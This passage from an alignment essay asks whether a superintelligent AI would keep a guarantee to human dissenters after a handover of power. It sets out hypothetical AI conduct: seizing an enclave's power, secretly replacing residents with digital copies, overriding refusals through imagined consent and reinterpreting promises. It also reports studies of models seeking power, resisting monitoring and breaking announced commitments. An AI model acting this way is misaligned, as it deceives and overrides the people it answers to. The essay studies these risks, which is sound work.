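Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader argument about leverage in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) helped prepare the supplement. One of its pages, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions. The mice vote by running over a board with the options written on it. MIRI predicts that humans would soon hold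 almost all the power, although nobody could say exactly when or describe the new government.

Dissenters in an enclave ask for much less than the mice have. They leave nearly everything to the AI and decide nothing outside their own borders. This gives the AI less reason to break the arrangement, but it gives the dissenters no more power to defend it. People set land aside for wild animals, but as MIRI observes, they protect animals according to human values and tastes.

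### What the promise buys before the handover

Before the handover, the AI or its builders may need people's support. They can offer an enclave in return, since people who would otherwise fight the project might accept it if promised a protected place to live. The economist Roger Myerson studied promises of this kind among human rulers, and his results suggest that this one would serve no purpose once it had won the support needed for the handover.

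*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models an island that yields a steady income to whoever rules it. A leader has to defeat the current ruler in battle and then challengers, who arrive at random. He needs captains, who fight for him only because he promises them an income if he wins. After the victory, he can save money by not paying them.

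Myerson gives an example in which the island's income is 90 per period, the discount rate is 5%, and a challenger arrives every five periods on average. In equilibrium, each side has 30 captains, and a leader has to promise each of his captains 2.5 per period to make fighting worth the risk, so he pays out 75 and keeps 15. By Myerson's formula, future income is worth 100 to a ruler who pays everyone and 360 to a ruler who pays nobody and keeps all 90 until the next challenger removes him.

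If the captains could only refuse to fight next time, this ruler would cheat them. They would foresee this, so nobody would fight for him. But if the captains meet at a court where they can depose him as soon as he cheats one of them, he gains nothing by cheating, so he pays them. An ambitious leader therefore has good reason to set up a court with the power to remove him.

The threat to stay at home next time also weakens as challengers become rarer. In Myerson's model, it can make a ruler pay out at most 80% of his income when a challenger arrives every five periods on average. The limit falls to about 17% if one arrives every hundred periods, and to zero if none ever arrives.

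The handover would be a final victory for the AI. It would face no later challengers, and the dissenters' earlier support would be of no further use to it. A court able to depose the AI would give it a reason to keep its promise, but no human court could do that after the handover. People who understood this beforehand would give little weight to a promise from a purely self-interested AI. The offer of an enclave would win over only those who trusted the AI's values or misjudged its incentives.

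MIRI's *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, considers a similar bargain, in which humans make a weak AI smarter on condition that it treats humanity well once it is superintelligent. Humans could not tell an AI that would keep the deal from one that would break it, so they would treat both the same way. An AI with inhumane aims would therefore already have its reward by the time it had to keep its promise, and would gain nothing by keeping it.

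This argument works only if the AI's dispositions are hidden. If people could see which AIs would keep their word, only those AIs would get the deal, so an AI would benefit from being one of them. *Honorable AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketches a plan built around an AI that keeps its promises even in extreme situations, and assumes that people could detect lies about the deals involved.

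Developers might also try to train an AI to keep its word. MIRI's *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* predicts that the resulting preference would resemble real promise-keeping about as much as a taste for ice cream resembles reproductive success. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, and they ended up wanting ice cream. This example shows that selection can produce wants that miss its target, but we can't infer from it how far training an AI to keep promises would miss.

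### Observers elsewhere

Even an AI with no equal on Earth might one day meet an equal from elsewhere. If it expected to deal with another civilisation, it could show that it was trustworthy by keeping its promise to the dissenters. Bostrom has used the term "cosmic host" for powerful beings elsewhere whose preferences a new superintelligence might have reason to respect.

Suppose the AI expects to meet the other civilisation in 1,000 periods, and that good relations would then be worth a million units per period for ever. Seizing the enclave still gains it 2 units per period. With d = 0.9999, the AI would keep its promise if it saw even a one in 450,000 chance that a breach would ruin those relations. With d = 0.99, the chance would have to be about 5%, because the AI would give little weight to a meeting so far off. As in Thompson's model, patience helps the dissenters because a breach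 leads to a lasting loss. The enclave's small size also helps, because the AI would gain little by seizing it and could lose far more.

But when such tiny probabilities can decide whether the AI keeps its promise, it also has to consider the small chance of being observed by a civilisation that agrees with the verdict. That civilisation might think worse of an AI that had left 10 gigawatts with people who got so little welfare out of them. If the AI thought the two kinds of observer equally likely, and their reactions equally important, the two effects would cancel out.

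The observers would also have to learn what had happened. The AI could write whatever history it liked, and nobody at another star could detect a change of 10 gigawatts. The observers might find out by examining the AI's memory, but if they could do that, they might also be able to check directly whether the AI would keep its promises to them.

MIRI's page on the rule of law argues that two AIs dealing with each other might inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third AI that both trust, and so wouldn't need to judge each other by how they had treated humans. MIRI also doubts that AIs would hold a theft from humans against the thief, just as someone who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn doesn't conclude that he is a thief. An AI could respect the property of other AIs and ignore that of humans without inconsistency.

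The comparison with the hen leaves out two things that matter in the dissenters' case. The man never promised the hen that she could keep her eggs, whereas the AI made the dissenters an explicit promise in words they understood. Also, people who see the man take the eggs know they will never be hens, but a civilisation that might one day be weaker than the AI has more reason to ask how it treats those who cannot fight back.

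That gives the AI a motive to keep its promise only if it expects such a civilisation to exist, discover a breach and care about it. It would have to form these expectations before meeting anyone, and it could revise them at any time.

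## Whether good values are enough

An AI with no equals has little self-interested reason to keep its promise, so the dissenters' best hope is that it has good values. Further safeguards then seem pointless, including any *commitment device*, which penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. A safe whose key belongs to someone else is one example. If the AI is aligned, meaning that it has the values its builders intended, it will keep its promise without such a device, and if it is misaligned, a superintelligence will find a way around any device that humans can build.

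Both halves of this dilemma are overstated. Some devices might rely on limits that no amount of intelligence can remove, such as the speed of light. A device could also reassure people who live under an aligned AI but can't otherwise know that it is aligned.

The larger difficulty is that even an aligned AI could break the guarantee. The builders wanted the AI to carry out the verdict and also to protect the people who refuse it. An AI could sincerely hold both aims, think about them for a century, and conclude that the enclave's electricity ought to go to the digital beneficiaries. It would then break the guarantee because it believed this was right, without having become selfish or deceived anyone.

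The usual tests of an AI's character might not detect this in advance. Bentham's Bulldog lists six things to look for before giving AIs the most important decisions: alignment, skill at philosophy, reluctance to lock in values, coherence, intelligence, and a good record on smaller decisions. An AI could have all six and still be willing to break a promise it had come to believe was wrong. Reluctance to lock in values might even make it more willing to do so.

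### Constraints and weighed goods

The AI's behavior depends on how it treats the guarantee. If it treats the guarantee as a *constraint*, it rules out every action that would break the guarantee and chooses the best of the remaining ones. If it treats the guarantee as a *weighed good*, it assigns a penalty to breaking the guarantee and does so whenever the benefits exceed that penalty.

The invented enclave shows how much these two policies differ. Shulman and Bostrom's example implied that each resident's power could support 120 digital minds. Suppose instead that a digital mind needs 20 watts, about as much as a human brain. The enclave's 10 gigawatts could then run 500 million digital minds, or 500 for each dissenter. If a year of life is worth one unit of welfare to either a human or a digital mind, seizing the power yields a net gain of 499 million units a year. Even if a digital mind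 gained only a hundredth as much welfare per year as a human, the 500 minds would together have five times the welfare of the resident they replaced.

An AI that maximises welfare would therefore take the power, though it could do so kindly. It might scan the residents while they slept and run them as digital copies in a simulated enclave. The copies would need 20 megawatts, leaving enough for 499 million other minds, and they might wake up without noticing any difference. The AI could sincerely regard this as the best outcome for everyone, even though many of the dissenters would have been horrified by it and refused.

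Telling the AI to value promises might not change its decision. If it counts breaking the guarantee as a one-off loss of a trillion units, the gain from the seizure would exceed that loss in a little over 2,000 years. An AI that looked further ahead than that, and cared about later years as much as earlier ones, would break the guarantee at once. If it instead credits itself with 600 million units for every year it keeps its word, it would leave the enclave alone only until better hardware cut the needs of a digital mind from 20 watts to 16. The same power could then run 625 million minds, so the yearly gain from seizing it would exceed the credit and the AI would break the guarantee.

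| Situation | AI that maximises welfare | AI that holds the guarantee as a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A digital mind needs 20 watts | Takes the power and runs 500 minds per resident | Leaves the power alone |
| A digital mind needs 2 watts | Has about ten times as much to gain | Leaves the power alone |
| Residents could be equally happy as digital copies | Copies them, with or without asking | Offers to copy them and accepts a refusal |
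| Breaking one enclave's guarantee would stop outsiders from destroying two others | Breaks it if total welfare rises | Keeps it and looks for another way to help |

The last row depends on how the builders word the constraint. An AI that aims to minimise broken guarantees would sacrifice one enclave to save two. A constraint on the AI's own conduct forbids this, even though more people may suffer.

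Many people would find an absolute constraint hard to accept and want an exception for extreme cases. The builders could let the AI break the guarantee if the power would support more than 10,000 digital minds per dissenter. But an exception based on a ratio gets easier to meet as technology improves. Although that threshold looks remote at a ratio of 500, the ratio would pass it once a digital mind needed less than one watt.

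On these numbers, the constraint also prevents nearly half a billion good lives from beginning. Population ethicists disagree about how bad this is. A *totalist* judges a population by its total welfare and would see an enormous loss. On many *person-affecting* views, there is no moral reason to create extra happy people, so leaving the enclave alone wrongs nobody. That defence works for digital minds that do not yet exist, but it would be much weaker if digital minds already existed and needed the power to stay alive.

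### What training has produced so far

Experiments on existing models give some idea of what happens when developers train an AI to have a good character. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, trained models on answers that another model, or sometimes the same one, had revised to fit a written list of principles. One list described an agent that is virtuous in Aristotle's sense, meaning honest and just but also autonomous and conscious of its own worth. Another described a subordinate agent that takes its goals from human authorities. A third covered general helpfulness and harmlessness.

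The more the models were trained to be virtuous, the more they showed attitudes and behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, including seeking power, wanting freedom from monitoring, and standing their ground. The virtuous models did especially well on ordinary safety tests, such as whether they would refuse to help make weapons. The subordinate models were the least inclined to seek power or resist control, but people could most easily get them to do harm.

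The experiments' design partly explains the result, since a model trained to value autonomy is likely to resist control. The models were also far from superintelligent, and the experiments did not test whether they would keep a promise to people they disagreed with. Still, the firmness that would stop a virtuous AI from betraying the dissenters under pressure could also make it override them. Making the AI subordinate to humans wouldn't solve the problem either, because whoever gives the orders before the handover could turn it against the enclave, and afterwards no human authority could make it obey.

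*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of promises, comes closer to the dissenters' problem. It tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six games where players announce a move and then privately choose one. In one game, players share a lake and lose it if they catch too many fish. The models departed from their announced moves in 56.6% of cases, mostly in their own interests. The study classed a departure as altruistic if the player accepted no gain, or a loss, to help the group. A benevolent breach of the guarantee would resemble these altruistic departures if the AI gained nothing by it.

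In most of their written reasoning, the models showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise. They seem to have worked out the best move afresh, without treating the announcement as a constraint or giving any weight to keeping it. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, which carried no penalty and were not binding, and each game lasted one round. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to depart from an assigned announcement would probably depart from its own as well. That is a guess, and people often feel more strongly bound by promises they chose to make.

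### The case for AIs that change their minds

One response is to lock in the AI's values before the handover, so that it never reconsiders the guarantee. Bentham's Bulldog thinks locking in anything close to current values would be a disaster, and makes a serious case for AIs that change their values through moral argument.

Totalists disagree with *critical-level* theorists, who hold that an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above a certain level. The critical-level theorists' ideal world might achieve only about 1% of the possible value by totalist standards, and the totalists' ideal world might be actively bad by critical-level standards. Philosophers have not settled this question, and a civilisation that locks in the wrong answer loses nearly all the value it could have had. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world shaped by a compromise among reasonable theories would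 have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world nobody steers would have less than a tenth of the compromise's value.

Past societies oppressed people because of their race, sex or religion, so we have little reason to trust today's moral views. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be very suspicious if ours were the first society without a grave moral error. Few people would want the ancient Egyptians to have fixed everyone's values permanently. Without a lock-in, values will change anyway, probably towards whichever ones spread most efficiently, so it seems better for careful reflection to guide the change.

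This is a strong argument against imposing one generation's morality on the whole cosmos, but it gives less reason to expect AIs to reflect well. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, concedes that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable and that AI is likely, but not guaranteed, to succeed at philosophy. If an AI changed its mind about an enclave of dissenters, they would have no sure way to tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or made a mistake.

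### Whether the protected region would survive reflection

Bentham's Bulldog treats human control of the solar system as a way to lock in the most important human values nearby. The protected region is therefore an exception to the case against lock-in. It would stay protected only if the AI, as it kept reflecting, continued to find the exception justified.

Several of the essay's own arguments count against guaranteeing a region to communities that refuse the verdict. If today's morality probably contains grave errors, the region will preserve them. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over wiser AIs to an amateur's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, and a guarantee gives people that kind of veto over one part of space. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that taking decisions away from humans would be worthwhile because it could benefit at least billions of beings for every human who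 lost a say. An AI could apply the same reasoning to resources. If digital minds need 20 watts each, the Sun's output could run more than two quadrillion of them for every person now alive.

Once the AIs control every other star, they no longer need to leave one to humans to get the rest. Their remaining reasons to honour the original bargain would have to be moral.

Bentham's Bulldog, who hopes for AIs that are honourable as well as wise, could best reply that such reasons may be very strong. An honourable AI would not abandon a promise whenever it found a better plan. People would have given up control because they relied on its word, so if it took back what it had promised them, it would have gained power on terms it did not honour. An AI that reflected well might see this more clearly than people do.

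Moral uncertainty would help too. The essay proposes a parliament of moral theories, to be used only if there are no objective moral truths. In its example, totalists have 50% of the seats, supporters of person-affecting views 30%, and critical-level theorists 20%. The totalists would lack a majority for seizing the enclave to create new minds. They might also gladly leave it alone in return for votes on something larger, because 10 gigawatts is a tiny part of what the AI controls.

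These considerations make it plausible that a reflective AI would spare the enclave, but they don't make the enclave secure, because ordinary morality allows people to break promises in emergencies. Someone who has promised to meet a friend should still stop to pull a drowning stranger out of a river. Digital minds that nobody has created aren't in danger as the stranger is, but an AI might come to think that this difference doesn't matter. Even if reflection leads it to conclude that promises bind it, further reflection could lead it to find an exception.

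### Breaking the promise for someone's good

The AI might also break the guarantee for the good of the people it protects. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI may resist what people say they want for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. A commenter on the essay at Forethought asked whether AIs that found human values mistaken would take control "with or without our consent". In an enclave, these questions are likely to come up first over children.

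The founders refused the verdict, but their children never made that choice. If the population stays at one million and people live for 80 years, about 12,500 children are born each year, and after a century hardly any founders are left. The AI could reasonably say that it promised to respect the founders' choice, and that nobody has asked the children whether they also refuse.

This is a good reason to protect a child from violence or confinement, but it can also become a reason to abolish the enclave. A child outside might live for centuries with perfect health care, and by that standard every childhood in the enclave is a deprivation. The guarantee would be safer if it set a fixed minimum, such as safety, food, schooling and knowledge of the right to leave, and barred the AI from comparing a child's life with the best one available elsewhere. The remedy should also match the harm. A beaten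 child needs a safe home, which the AI can provide without taking 10 gigawatts from everyone else.

Suffering inside the enclave gives the AI another reason to intervene, and not all of that suffering would be human. The residents could run digital minds and treat them appallingly. With 1% of their electricity, they could support five million of these minds, or five for each resident. An unconditional ban on interference would protect anyone who mistreated them.

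Animals are a harder case. Bentham's Bulldog points out that almost every sentient being is a wild animal, and thinks the case for counting their suffering is strong. An AI that agreed might see a forest in the enclave as a place of mass suffering and decide to redesign or remove it. An environmentalist who had refused the verdict to preserve nature would then lose the nature that the enclave existed to protect.

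*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), which proposes an engineered belief system for AIs, contains a rule that would settle some of these cases. The AI never substitutes its own choice for a person's, but it may protect someone from another person's coercion or harm. Under this rule, it could rescue a beaten child but would have to leave alone an adult who had chosen a hard life. The rule doesn't settle what to do about animals, since they make no choices of the relevant kind and much of their suffering has no human cause. The founders would have to decide in advance whether the guarantee covers animals, and either decision has drawbacks.

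### Consent from an imagined self

The AI could also argue that the dissenters have already agreed, or would have if they had thought about it properly:

1. A dissenter refuses the verdict.
2. The AI predicts that this person would accept it after learning more and reflecting for longer.
3. It treats the predicted acceptance as the person's real consent.
4. So it can end the enclave without acting against anyone's real will.

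The reasoning has some appeal. Bentham's Bulldog imagines someone about to drink a liquid without knowing that it is poisoned. They would not want it if they knew more, which gives them a reason not to drink it now. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that people have reason to pursue what their idealised selves would care about, but does not claim that AIs may force them to. Step 3 depends on that further claim.

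Step 3 can cancel any refusal because it doesn't take the dissenter's actual answer into account. The AI also decides how much imagined learning and reflection to add. If the imagined person still refuses after ten years of thought, the AI can try a hundred. It can even treat the refusal as a sign that the person has not reflected enough. The AI would already have made this prediction for many dissenters, since a verdict in the style of coherent extrapolated volition is based on such predictions.

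The argument that dissenters would consent on reflection adds even less if all careful reflection reaches the same conclusions. On Forethought's podcast, the essay's author expected "what is objectively good" and "what humans would want on reflection" to converge. If they do, every idealised self would approve of whatever was best, so saying that the dissenters would consent would only repeat the AI's opinion that ending the enclave is good.

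A surgeon can operate on an unconscious stranger on the assumption that nearly anyone would agree, but cannot use the same assumption to operate on a competent adult who has said no. Imagined consent stands in for an answer only when a person cannot give one, so it does not apply to the dissenters, who have already refused.

A rule for the enclave could follow the same principle by letting the AI reduce or end a person's protection only if that person, as they are now, has agreed. A prediction that they would agree would never count. The AI could still use predictions to reach the verdict it carries out elsewhere. In the case of the poisoned drink, the AI would tell the person about the poison. Neyman proposes a similar rule for groups in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, where changes to the AI's duties would require consensus among the world's major powers.

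The rule would sometimes leave people worse off, because some dissenters would make mistakes that they would later have thanked the AI for preventing. The original deal might also have been a mistake. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth and most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little. Dissenters might likewise accept 10 kilowatts each before they understood what they were giving up.

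Forethought suggests that the parties to an early deal could let an agreed future AI model cancel it if the deal was badly conceived when they made it, but not merely because they regret the outcome. This could help dissenters who had settled for too little. But the guarantor might be the only AI left to decide, and it could use the clause to free itself from the guarantee. The clause would be safer if only the residents could invoke it.

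A more serious weakness of an actual-consent rule is that a superintelligence might be able to talk people into almost anything. The guarantee could forbid the AI to campaign for changes and require each person to confirm their agreement a year later. It could also let residents give up only their own shares of power, so that a majority could not sign away everyone else's. If 999,999 people agreed to leave, the last one would still have 10 kilowatts, but there would be no doctor left in the enclave.

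## How a guarantee can change meaning without being broken

If only a dissenter's actual consent can end their protection, the AI can't replace a real refusal with an imagined agreement. But it can still change its mind about what the protection consists of. Suppose the guarantee contains this clause:

> No one may harm persons in the enclave or prevent their leaving.

*Reinterpretation* is a change in what the guarantor takes the guarantee to require while the wording stays the same. For example, the AI could come to treat the clause as requiring much less than the founders expected.

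Suppose the residents wake up one winter morning to find that the AI has cut off their electricity. If it admits that the clause forbids this, it has openly broken its promise. If it no longer cares about the clause, its values have changed, though it may still read the words exactly as the founders did. If it cut the power because a fault had made the cables deadly, it has correctly applied the clause to a new fact. If it now thinks that "harm" covers only physical injury, so that a cold, dark house doesn't count, it has reinterpreted the clause.

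These explanations can overlap. An AI that has come to want the enclave's 10 gigawatts may find a narrow reading of "harm" more persuasive than it once would have, as people do with contracts they regret. *Drift* means only those changes in the AI's values or readings that its original version would reject.

Reinterpreting a guarantee is the hardest change to tell apart from applying it correctly. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges who must apply old rules to cases nobody foresaw. He cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that anyone making rules for the future is handicapped by ignorance of the facts to come and uncertainty about their own aims. For example, the founders may never have decided whether a digital copy of a resident is a person, in which case the AI has to decide without an answer from them.

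An AI that treats the guarantee as a constraint also has this problem, because it must first decide which actions would break the guarantee. Penalties have the same weakness, since anyone who might punish a breach must first agree that one has occurred. Every resident would recognise an open seizure of the power as a breach, but some might agree with a new reading of the guarantee if the AI gave a good argument for it.

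### New readings of one clause

Telling the AI to read the clause narrowly would not be safe, because some narrow readings remove protection and others give the AI an excuse to interfere.

| Words | A reading that removes protection | A reading that invites interference |
|---|---|---|
| "No one" | Residents and outsiders, but not the AI | Everyone, including parents who set strict rules |
| "harm" | Physical injury only | Any life worse than the one available outside |
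| "persons" | Only those able to give a reasoned refusal, which leaves out small children | Every animal and digital mind in the enclave |
| "leaving" | Walking through the gate, even with nowhere to go | Having been taught enough about the outside to want to go |

The reading that exempts the AI is somewhat plausible. Hobbes's sovereign was not a party to the agreement he enforced, and an AI might likewise conclude that a clause it enforces applies only to others.

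The enclave's clause contains both a ban on harm and a right to leave but doesn't rank them, so a broad reading of "harm" can also cancel the right to leave. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or, by doing nothing, to let them come to harm. GPT-4 had heard that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of this insisted on going to the lobby, it locked them in the lift to keep them safe. After being told that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that further confinement risked doing more harm than good.

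A broader reading of the word "persons" could change the enclave even more. If the residents ran five million digital minds and each counted as a person, humans would be only a sixth of the persons in the enclave, and the AI could say it was protecting the majority from the humans.

Two new interpretations of a guarantee can together permit an action that neither would permit alone. An AI that treated the guarantee as a constraint would at first refuse to replace sleeping residents with digital copies. But it might come to believe that a copy is the same person as the original, and that people who notice no difference have not been harmed. It could then move everyone into a simulation and sincerely report that it had harmed nobody and that anyone could leave.

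The AI might also read an emergency exception into the clause. Some founders would accept one, for example if closing the border for a month would stop a plague. But the AI would decide what counts as an emergency and when it is over. A totalist AI could declare a permanent emergency over the loss of all the digital lives that the enclave's power might have supported.

Small changes to how a guarantee is read can be just as damaging. Suppose each revision keeps 95% of the cases that the previous reading protected. After 50 revisions, only about 8% of the original cases still have protection. Each revision looks like a minor correction to someone who compares it only with the reading before it. Comparing it with the founders' reading would show that more than 14% of the original cases had lost protection by the third revision.

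### When the AI's picture of the world changes

An AI might change how it reads the clause without looking for a loophole. Each word in the clause refers to something in the AI's model of the world, and the AI will keep improving that model. De Blanc (2011) calls such a model an *ontology* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. If programmers state a goal in terms of one ontology and the agent then adopts a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined, a problem de Blanc calls an *ontological crisis*.

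In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. It can't tell which states of the world its goal favours until it translates the goal into the terms of its new model.

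De Blanc's method translates backwards. Let U(o) be the value that the goal gives to each state o in the old model. He looks for a map, φ, that matches each state n in the new model to one or more old states, with a probability for each match. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that it matches:

V(n) = Σ φ(o | n) × U(o), summed over all old states o.

To choose φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map, from the old model to the new one. With a good pair of maps, either model can stand in for the other. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent's sensors will show should also match. He adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how far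 one probability distribution is from another, and picks the maps with the smallest total.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The last column of the table shows the result of applying his map to a different goal, standing in the second cell from the left.

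| Cell in the new model | Match in the old model | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Cell 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Cell 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end survives, because the corridor still has a right end and the agent can see it. The other goal becomes less precise, because only one position used to satisfy it and now a second position half satisfies it.

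"Person" may turn out to be more like the second cell than the right end. The founders pictured each person as having one body and one continuous life. A superintelligence might think in terms of copies, paused minds and merged minds. A translation in de Blanc's style could count a paused copy as half a person, which the founders would have found absurd.

His test for a good map could also miss the difference between a resident and a perfect digital copy. The test favors maps that preserve predictions, and the resident and the copy would say and do the same things, so a map chosen this way could match both to the same person in the old model. Many dissenters would insist that the difference mattered, even if no sensor could detect it.

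Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because readings are only a proxy for what people want in the world. An AI whose goal was to have the enclave's cameras show healthy residents could achieve it by playing the cameras a recording.

De Blanc presented his method as a first attempt. It covers only simple models with a limited number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. His program found different maps depending on where its search began, and he reported the best of ten runs. People can see which map is sensible when there are only five cells, but they couldn't check a map between a human's picture of the world and a superintelligence's that way.

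### Three signs of drift

Computers can copy the text of a guarantee for millions of years without an error. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that institutions run by AIs could pursue almost any chosen values for that long. But they point out that error correction doesn't prevent changes that come from correctly processing new information, and that an AI has to keep learning to act competently. They ask how anyone could tell drift from a proper response to new facts, and give three grounds for suspicion.

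An AI has probably drifted if its new aims contradict clearly stated values in a way any sensible listener would notice. Killing residents for their electricity, for example, would plainly count as harm. But a gradual reinterpretation would seldom be this obvious, because each new reading would have some argument in its favour.

Describing the AI's plans to an earlier version of it might reveal less obvious drift. Finnveden and colleagues suspect drift if a short but faithful summary would convince a less-informed version that the AI had broken a rule it never wanted broken. If the original AI heard that its successor had moved the residents into a simulation without asking them, it would probably object. It would not object if it heard only that all the residents were healthy and free to leave, which is also true under the new reading.

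Much therefore depends on who writes the summary. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having limited AI systems look for accurate summaries that the less-informed version would reject, and letting that version question the newer one about its reasoning. This would catch more drift, but it would also raise false alarms, because an accurate summary can make an acceptable act sound wrong. For example, some heart operations could be accurately summarized as strangers drugging a resident, cutting open his chest and stopping his heart.

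An AI's reading is also suspect if it depends on things the AI thinks should not matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. To test for this, an institution could start many copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders and compare their answers. Suppose the copies consider whether scanning a resident and destroying the body counts as harm. If those that hear about the body first mostly say yes, and those that hear about the preserved memories first mostly say no, the clause has not settled the question. Finnveden and colleagues say a cautious institution could then choose an option that is less than ideal but certainly not catastrophic. For the enclave, that would mean leaving the residents and their power alone.

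If all hundred copies agreed, this would be weaker evidence than it seems, because they have the same training and the same blind spots. They could all arrive at the same convenient reading whatever order they heard the arguments in. The test is good at catching random drift but much worse at catching a steady pull in one direction, such as the pull that arises when the enclave's power would be useful for carrying out the verdict.

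These checks are meant for an institution that wants to avoid drift. Finnveden and colleagues note that if it were worried enough, it could refuse to consider troublesome arguments or even stop all progress in philosophy. This would also stop the AI from learning that something it had thought harmless was hurting people. In the enclave's case, the AI would run the checks on itself. Even if it kept copies of its original version to act as judges, it would decide when to consult them.

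### How far current models disagree about the same rule

Nobody can yet find out how a superintelligence would read the clause, but researchers have tested how current models read similar rules. In one study, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models. They asked five openly available models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied with each rule.

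For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested, and for two rules this happened in over 85%. One of those two requires a response to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, which is close to what people would ask of a guarantor. These figures make the disagreement look larger than it is, because a single dissenter counts as a split. If each of five models independently gave the less common answer just 13% of the time, they would split in about half of all cases.

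He and colleagues also looked at cases where a broad reading of a rule, based on its purpose, and a narrow one, based on its text, led to opposite answers. When nobody told the models how to read the rules, all five leaned towards the broad reading overall, especially for a rule about supporting life, liberty and personal security. A guarantor with the same habit would be more likely to intrude on the enclave to prevent harm than to ignore harm there.

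One of the two ways He and colleagues reduced the disagreement was to tell all five models to use the same method of reading, taken from a set of 12 based on the methods of American courts. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no method, although the methods that helped varied from rule to rule.

In a separate experiment, a small model rewrote five other rules, and one larger model judged each version using all 12 methods. On a scale from 0 (all 12 readings agree) to 1 (an even split), disagreement fell from 0.413 to 0.033 for a rule about threats to humanity, and from 0.345 to 0.096 for a rule about privacy, property and association. Because only one model did the judging, the result doesn't show that different models would agree about the new wording.

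The rule about privacy and property also shows how a revision that increases agreement can change a promise. The original requires a response to "respect" these rights, and the revision requires it not to "infringe upon" them. A guarantor might have to stop thieves under the original wording, but not under the revision. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But He and colleagues accept that consistent readings may still differ from what the rule's makers intended.

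Stronger models disagree too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for its models. Each pair agreed 68% to 77% of the time, and most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules rather than mistakes.

Some of the disagreement between models comes from inconsistency within each model. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, asked models which of two answers a given principle favoured. Different models agreed 73% of the time, but a single model agreed with itself only about 81% of the time. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if every reader were the same model. A guarantor this inconsistent might protect a resident one day and not the next. A superintelligence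 could well be more consistent, but it might still read the guarantee differently from the founders.

Very detailed rules have produced the largest improvements. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) replaced short definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with long documents, one of them more than 300 lines long. Disagreement between models fell by a factor of up to 57. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 22.9 to 0.4 disagreements per thousand conversations when judging whether a conversation showed an intention to harass. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, so independent confirmation would be useful.

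The three strongest models still produced 191 disagreements under the long definitions. In most of the sample that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, each model relied on a different provision of the same document, and a human could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. If the founders wrote 300 lines about "harm", some of those lines would conflict. People can settle such conflicts and add the answers to the text before the handover, but afterwards the AI would settle them.

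The founders could at least look for ambiguous wording while they can still change it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure ambiguity by asking a varied group of people whether a rule permits or prohibits particular acts. Each act scores 4x(1 − x), where x is the share of judgements that the rule permits it. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if opinion divides evenly. The rule's score is the average over all the acts.

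**Example – Scoring the clause**

*This case is invented.*

Ten people read the clause. All ten think it prohibits an outsider from shooting a resident, which gives a disagreement score of 0. Eight think it prohibits the AI from copying residents without asking, and two think it permits this, which gives 0.64. Five think it prohibits closing the border during an epidemic, and five think it permits this, which gives 1. The average is about 0.55, and the founders now know that they should address epidemics.

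A low score would cover only the acts that somebody thought to ask about. But the method might discourage negotiators from leaving a promise vague, as they sometimes do, in the hope that more people will accept it. When Dong and colleagues applied an automated version of their measure to two large public discussions, more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support.

### Hong Kong's Basic Law

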